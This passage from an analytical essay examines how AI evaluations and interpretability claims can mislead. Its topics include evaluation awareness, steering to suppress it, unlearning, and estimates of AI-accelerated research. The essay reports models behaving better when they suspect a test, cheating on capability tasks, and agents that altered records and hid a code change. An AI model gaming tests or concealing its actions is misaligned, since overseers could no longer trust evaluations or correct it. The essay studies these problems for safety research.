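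Scores on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to work that requires judgement. For the November update, METR added some tasks that require it. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) similarly warns that a high benchmark score need not translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. British officials ran weekly sessions in which specialists used frontier models to scan the government's public code.

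Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI researchers have no scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. He concludes that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. In Irregular's tests of finding flaws in real systems, for example, the size of GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the challenges used. Astra's success rate was 4.5 times Sol's on easy challenges (63% against 14%) and 2.3 times on hard ones (39% against 17%), while neither model solved any in the top category.

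Time horizons partly avoid this problem because they are measured in hours, which are a real unit. But going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may not be the same size of improvement as going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks.

### When the model suspects a test

In a propensity test, the model's reasoning or answer may include a remark that the situation looks like a test, and the model may then behave better than it otherwise would. This intercurrent event has no close parallel in ordinary software benchmarks.

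Suppose testers collect 1,000 transcripts. In 300 the model voices suspicion, and 1% of those contain bad behaviour. Of the other 700, 5% do. That makes 3 + 35 = 38 bad transcripts, or 3.8% overall. If the testers drop the suspicious transcripts, the rate is 5%. Neither figure is the rate had the model never suspected a test. Let q be the rate of bad behaviour that the 300 would have shown without suspicion. The rate they want is

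(35 + 300q) / 1,000

which is 5% only if q is also 5%. There are reasons to doubt that. Testers often write extreme scenarios to tempt a model, and those may be both the easiest to recognise and the most likely to produce bad behaviour. If q is 20%, the answer is 9.5%. The transcripts alone allow anything from 3.5% to 33.5%.

In clinical terms, 3.8% is the treatment policy answer and the target is a hypothetical one, while dropping transcripts resembles comparing only the patients who stayed on their drug. The treatment policy answer would suit real use if the model suspected a test as often in real use as it does in the test. If it instead suspects a test in 10% of its real work, the work is otherwise like the test, and q is 5%, then its propensity in real use is 4.6%, which differs from both the test result and the unsuspecting rate.

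The same problem affects comparisons between models. If a newer model had the same 1% and 5% rates but voiced suspicion in 600 transcripts, its overall rate would be 2.6%. Bad behaviour would appear to have fallen by a third, even though the only change was how often the model recognised a test.

Unspoken suspicion adds further error to the estimate. If the model silently suspected a test in 200 of the 700 transcripts that showed no suspicion, and behaved badly in 1% of those 200, the other 500 would contain 33 of the 35 bad transcripts, a rate of 6.6% rather than 5%. Testers can't just ask the model, because a question such as "Does this look like a test?" can arouse suspicion, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Some researchers therefore look for signs of suspicion in the model's activations.

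*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 29% by a measure of this kind and suggests that behaviour in the remaining 71% of scenarios is a more reliable signal. That is true of those scenarios, but extending the result to all scenarios assumes that q matches the rate in the 71%.

Anthropic was more cautious with an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its system card, quoted by Willison, withholds the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing somebody for a crime. The model had often voiced suspicion in all three scenarios, and Anthropic expected that it was suspicious in many other runs without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publishes its results but cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It also asks readers to consider the results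 alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also distort a capability test by deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found deliberate underperformance unlikely but found many cases of cheating. Cheating is another intercurrent event. Counting a cheated task as a failure estimates how often the model solves tasks honestly, while counting it as a success estimates how often it passes the scoring program.

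### Suppressing the suspicion

Researchers can try to remove the suspicion and rerun the test instead of guessing q. They find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from real situations, for example by comparing its activations on prompts labelled as fiction and as reality. Then they steer the model by shifting its activations toward the side associated with real situations while it runs.

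Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that the model had become more aware of tests during the later stages of training, and that steering made it voice suspicion less often and sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the rate rose from 0% to 8% and calls the 8% figure more realistic.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

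These results are good evidence that an unsteered test can understate bad behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), a separate experiment, also found that changing models' awareness of being tested affected how often they complied with harmful requests. But the 8% figure estimates how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in the same scenarios when researchers push one direction in its activations by a chosen amount, not how often it misbehaves in use. It would equal the rate for an unsuspecting model only if the push removed all of the suspicion and changed nothing else.

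Each half of that condition could fail. If some suspicion survives, the steered rate may still be too low. If the direction also encodes the model's wariness of harmful requests, steering would make the model less careful in general, and the rate would be too high. The Mythos results are compatible with this possibility, since a loss of caution would show up first in cooperation with misuse. Like ablation, steering can also put the model in states that never occur naturally, so it needs a similar control, such as steering equally strongly in an unrelated direction.

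Even perfect suppression would leave the scenarios unchanged, and testers rarely draw them from ordinary use. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records and hid a code change. Researchers found these cases by exploring simulated settings where a failure would do harm. The cases show that such failures can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are because the researchers were searching for them.

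In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a model whose deployment behaviour they knew. They had trained it to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made the model behave in tests as it did in deployment. This is encouraging because they had derived the steering direction from the model before this training, so the direction could not have picked up anything about type hints from it. However, the researchers had created the link between test awareness and behaviour themselves. Test awareness and cautious behaviour may be harder to separate in a model that learned both during the same training.

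## How do unstated estimands mislead safety claims?

A safety claim can be wrong even when the measurement behind it is sound, because researchers may describe the result in everyday words that readers take to mean something the researchers didn't measure. This has happened with claims about where a model stores a fact, whether it has forgotten something, and whether AI is speeding up AI research.

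### Finding a fact and changing it

Suppose developers want to correct something false that a model has learned. An obvious plan is to find where the model stores it and edit the parameters there. Causal tracing, a form of denoising, is a common way to find the location. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and add random noise to its representation of "Paris", so that it no longer answers "France". Then they restore the original activations at one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, and measure how much of the probability of "France" returns.

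Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, already answered correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well editing that layer's MLP weights made the model give a chosen false answer. Their main editing method was ROME, whose designers had used average tracing results to decide which layers to edit.

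Larger tracing effects were not associated with more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, for which the layer explained less of the variance, and with other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to rephrased prompts. Tracing was no more useful when they erased facts instead of replacing them. It was most useful when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by training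 the model to give the true answer to a noised prompt, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Tracing and editing have different estimands. Tracing restores the model's original activations at one layer while the prompt is still noised, and measures the probability of the true answer. Editing changes the layer's parameters, uses a normal prompt, and measures the probability of a new answer. In clinical terms, the two estimands differ in treatment, population and variable.

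Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "France", layer 7 adds nothing, and the score for "Sweden" is 0. Noise removes the 4. Restoring layer 5's output brings it back, while restoring layer 7's output does nothing, so tracing places the fact in layer 5. But an engineer can edit layer 7 to add 6 to the score for "Sweden", which then exceeds the 4 for "France". Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and an edit to one can override what the others contribute.

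Later work casts further doubt on using successful edits as evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a model. In their example, edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as adjusting the whole model. Localisation can still help with editing if it identifies the right components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues reported that editing the components that look facts up, rather than components chosen mainly for their effect on the output, made the edits more robust to changes in question format and to attempts to reteach the model the old fact.

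### What does "the model no longer knows this" mean?

In the example with layers 5 and 7, the model now outputs "Sweden", but layer 5 still adds 4 to "France". Undoing the change to layer 7 restores the old answer. This matters for unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private details or instructions for making something dangerous.

A claim that unlearning worked could refer to at least three quantities:

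- How often the model answers a particular set of questions correctly.
- How far the model differs from one that never trained on the data. Because seeds vary, this is really a comparison between two distributions of models.
- How often the model answers correctly after somebody with a stated budget has tried to recover the knowledge, for example by fine-tuning it.

Here are invented results for a four-option multiple-choice test, before and after brief fine-tuning on related text that doesn't contain the answers.

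| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| After unlearning | 25% | 75% |
| Never trained on the documents | 45% | 48% |

The unlearned model scores 25%, the same as guessing, so a developer might announce that the model no longer knows the material. A model that never trained on the documents scores higher because it can work out some answers from other sources, so the unlearned model seems to know even less than that one. After fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores higher of the two, which shows that it had kept most of the knowledge.

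Real models behave somewhat like this. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first ones. The fine-tuning recovered 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge learned in pretraining. The design is good because the models could not have learned the tested facts from the fine-tuning.

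In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues took a model with unwanted knowledge and trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had never trained on that information. A few steps of fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back. When they instead trained a new, randomly initialised network on the outputs of an unlearned model, it picked up the behaviour but much less of the hidden ability. Two models can therefore give similar answers but respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

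Equivalence to a model that never saw the data doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They report that the models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use the information when it was in the prompt. A model equivalent to one trained without a person's records may satisfy a privacy regulator, but a developer worried about misuse needs the third quantity, with an attacker who may have search tools as well as fine-tuning.

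### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Claims about the pace of AI research often combine two comparisons. One is between the pace now and the pace at an earlier time. The other is between the pace now and what it would be now without help from AI. Only the second is the effect of AI. If g₀ is the earlier pace, g₁ the pace now and g₁* the pace now without AI's help, then

change over time = g₁ / g₀

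effect of AI = g₁ / g₁*

The first can be estimated from records of past models. The second includes g₁*, which nobody observes. With the earlier pace set to 1, these invented companies show how the two can differ:

| Company | Pace now | Pace now without AI | Change over time | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI is no help | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: AI offsets a slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
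| C: AI causes most of a speed-up | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| D: extra computing power causes a speed-up | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is mainly about change over time. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes the assessment as an 11-week study by a small team that reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

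The doubling comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4, which METR said might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. "Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at any level, which Lewis doubts.

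Estimating the effect of AI from this speed-up requires an estimate of how much of it AI caused. METR's tentative guess is about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2, as for company C, and AI makes research 1.67 times as fast. But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. If AI provided a tenth of the progress then, the pace now without any AI would be 1.1, and AI would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

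The evidence for the 80% is weaker than the evidence for the doubling, because no company repeated the year without AI. According to Lorica, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up, but thought that causes other than AI's help had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That explanation doesn't require AI to have done any of the research. Outsiders also can't properly check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

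Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, though people remained involved.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies. Even a steady pace wouldn't show that AI contributed nothing. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need AI's help just to keep its old pace, as company B does. The same effect could reconcile Google's report with an interview the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Alternatively, he may have been speaking loosely or describing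 changes since October.

News reports can omit the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the estimate as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and replaces a baseline period of about a year and a half with a single point in time. A reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic's staff do twice as much work.

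Staff productivity is a separate quantity. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and other work, such as choosing experiments, takes the other half. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so researchers finish 1.8 times as many projects in the same period. However fast coding becomes, they can't finish more than twice as many. Finishing more projects may not improve models proportionally, since the extra projects may be less promising.

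The choice of quantity affects safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company could also define a threshold by the speed-up it expects from future models, but that would be a forecast, and measurements of past models could not settle whether it was right.

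### Which questions can the evidence answer?

Even a clearly stated estimand may not be identifiable. An estimand is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. In the invented drug trial, enrolling more patients would not have narrowed the range of +25 to +70 points for those who could manage without rescue medicine on either treatment.

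Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this idea to research on the insides of models. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions by the evidence they require. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? If so, refusal is decodable from them.
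- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusal on the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

Evidence for one kind of claim does not in general establish another. For example, activations can predict refusal without causing it. Suppose an early layer detects violent language, and this changes some later activations and separately makes the model refuse. Those activations would predict refusal perfectly but have no effect on it. Observing the model on more prompts wouldn't reveal this, but changing only those activations and checking whether the model still refuses would.

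But researchers can observe counterfactuals in a language model directly by rerunning a prompt with one activation changed and the random choices fixed, so the hierarchy is a somewhat poor guide to what is difficult. As Joshi and colleagues also discuss, it is still hard to show that the activation represents refusal in particular, or that no other part of the model could do the same job.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to say what each feature means. But many different lists can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is a problem for the claim that the features are the concepts the model really uses.

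### Explanations from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with a neural network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They ran BERT with random, untrained parameters on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, also predicted this better than chance.

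A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words such as "wonderful". The probe's result therefore needn't be a statistical accident like the salmon's. If the estimand is how well a classifier can predict sentiment from the activations, the result may be correct. But it is misleading to report that the network has learned to represent sentiment, since this network had learned nothing.

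A natural control is to apply the same method to the trained network and to networks with random weights and the same architecture. If a probe scores 80% on the trained network and 65% on the random ones, and guessing would score 50%, then only half of the probe's 30-point advantage over guessing comes from training. Méloux and colleagues report that such a test removed some false discoveries and considerably shrank other effects. They consider it a very low bar, and rightly, because a trained network can contain information that it never uses.

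Methods other than probes are also affected. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. They attribute much of this to a lack of identifiability. If many explanations fit the same evidence, a search is likely to find one of them, and a small change in the method may lead to a different one.

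### How common is the problem?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) chose ten interpretability papers, several of them well known, and checked whether the researchers had said what their causal claims depended on. One person coded each paper. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three more did so in part. By Lin and Liu's criteria, no paper included a test that could have shown its assumptions to be false, although three had partial checks.

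In a larger audit of 30 papers, Lin and Liu report that none had a dedicated section on assumptions. However, the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The audit therefore supports claims about what abstracts disclose, but not about whole papers. The coders also judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a measure of success for a statement of assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. Their agreement was only moderate on this question, and it was poor on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

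Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a stronger causal conclusion than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper reported patching results and then referred to "the circuit", as if there could be only one. The rate was about the same inside and outside abstracts, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain it.

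That figure is also rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, and rerunning the same model through an automated procedure gave a rate of 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. Reclassifying the claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase lowered the main estimate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as the share of findings that are wrong, because an author who writes that a model "encodes" something may mean only that a probe can detect it.

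The two audits show that the problem occurs in prominent work and with several different methods. Neither used a random sample, so they don't establish how common it is across the field.

### Do useful tools need a stated target?

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others think interpretability should be judged by its usefulness. On this view, researchers should choose practical tasks that resemble their ultimate goal and keep whatever methods do well on them. ROME supports this view because it changed facts reliably at layer 6, even though tracing did not explain why that layer worked.

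But a tool tested this way does have an estimand, which is its success rate on the task. That rate may not hold when people use the tool elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues point to probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed, and argue that success on one task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would not hold on other tasks. Their reply is fair when the real use differs from the test, as it usually does in safety work. An engineer who can test a tool directly in the conditions where she will use it can reasonably do without a theory of the model's internals.

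Naming an estimand doesn't make it identifiable. It is reasonable to ask how fast research at Anthropic would have gone without AI, but data from the company's actual history can't determine this without further assumptions. Researchers can still report a range, as with the +25 to +70 points, or state the assumption that would narrow it. They can also choose an easier estimand if it is enough for their purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may require finding only the group of directions that together carry a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual directions.

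A more basic objection is that people must first choose the variables, and that choice is partly subjective. Hernán argued in 2016 that the medical question "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until somebody says how people's weight would change, since diet, surgery and illness affect health differently. "Does this component make the model honest?" has the same problem. If all the honest texts in an experiment are also formal, a feature that responds to formality will look like one for honesty.

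An explicit estimand lets other people check this judgement, though it can't remove it. Researchers can publish their definition of honesty with human-labelled examples, and a critic can then test the feature on texts that are honest but informal. Statistics will not settle whether the definition captures what matters, so people may still disagree about that.

Finally, researchers can choose an estimand after the fact because it makes their method look good. Critics could say this of the PBRF, and the statisticians who criticised E9(R1) worried that companies would choose strategies that favoured their drugs. Researchers have similar freedom when they choose the start date for a trend in AI progress. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview estimated that capabilities had recently grown at nearly double the earlier rate if the new trend began with one model, and at more than four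 times the earlier rate if it began with a slightly later one.

The usual remedy is to fix the estimand before seeing the results, as Kadu and colleagues did in their replication, and to report the main alternatives as well. This isn't always possible, because exploratory work often shows researchers what they should have asked. They can then say that they chose the question afterwards and test it on new data. Lin and Liu also want authors to state what supports each causal claim, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that such statements could become boilerplate. A reviewer can guard against that by asking what result would have made the authors withdraw the claim.
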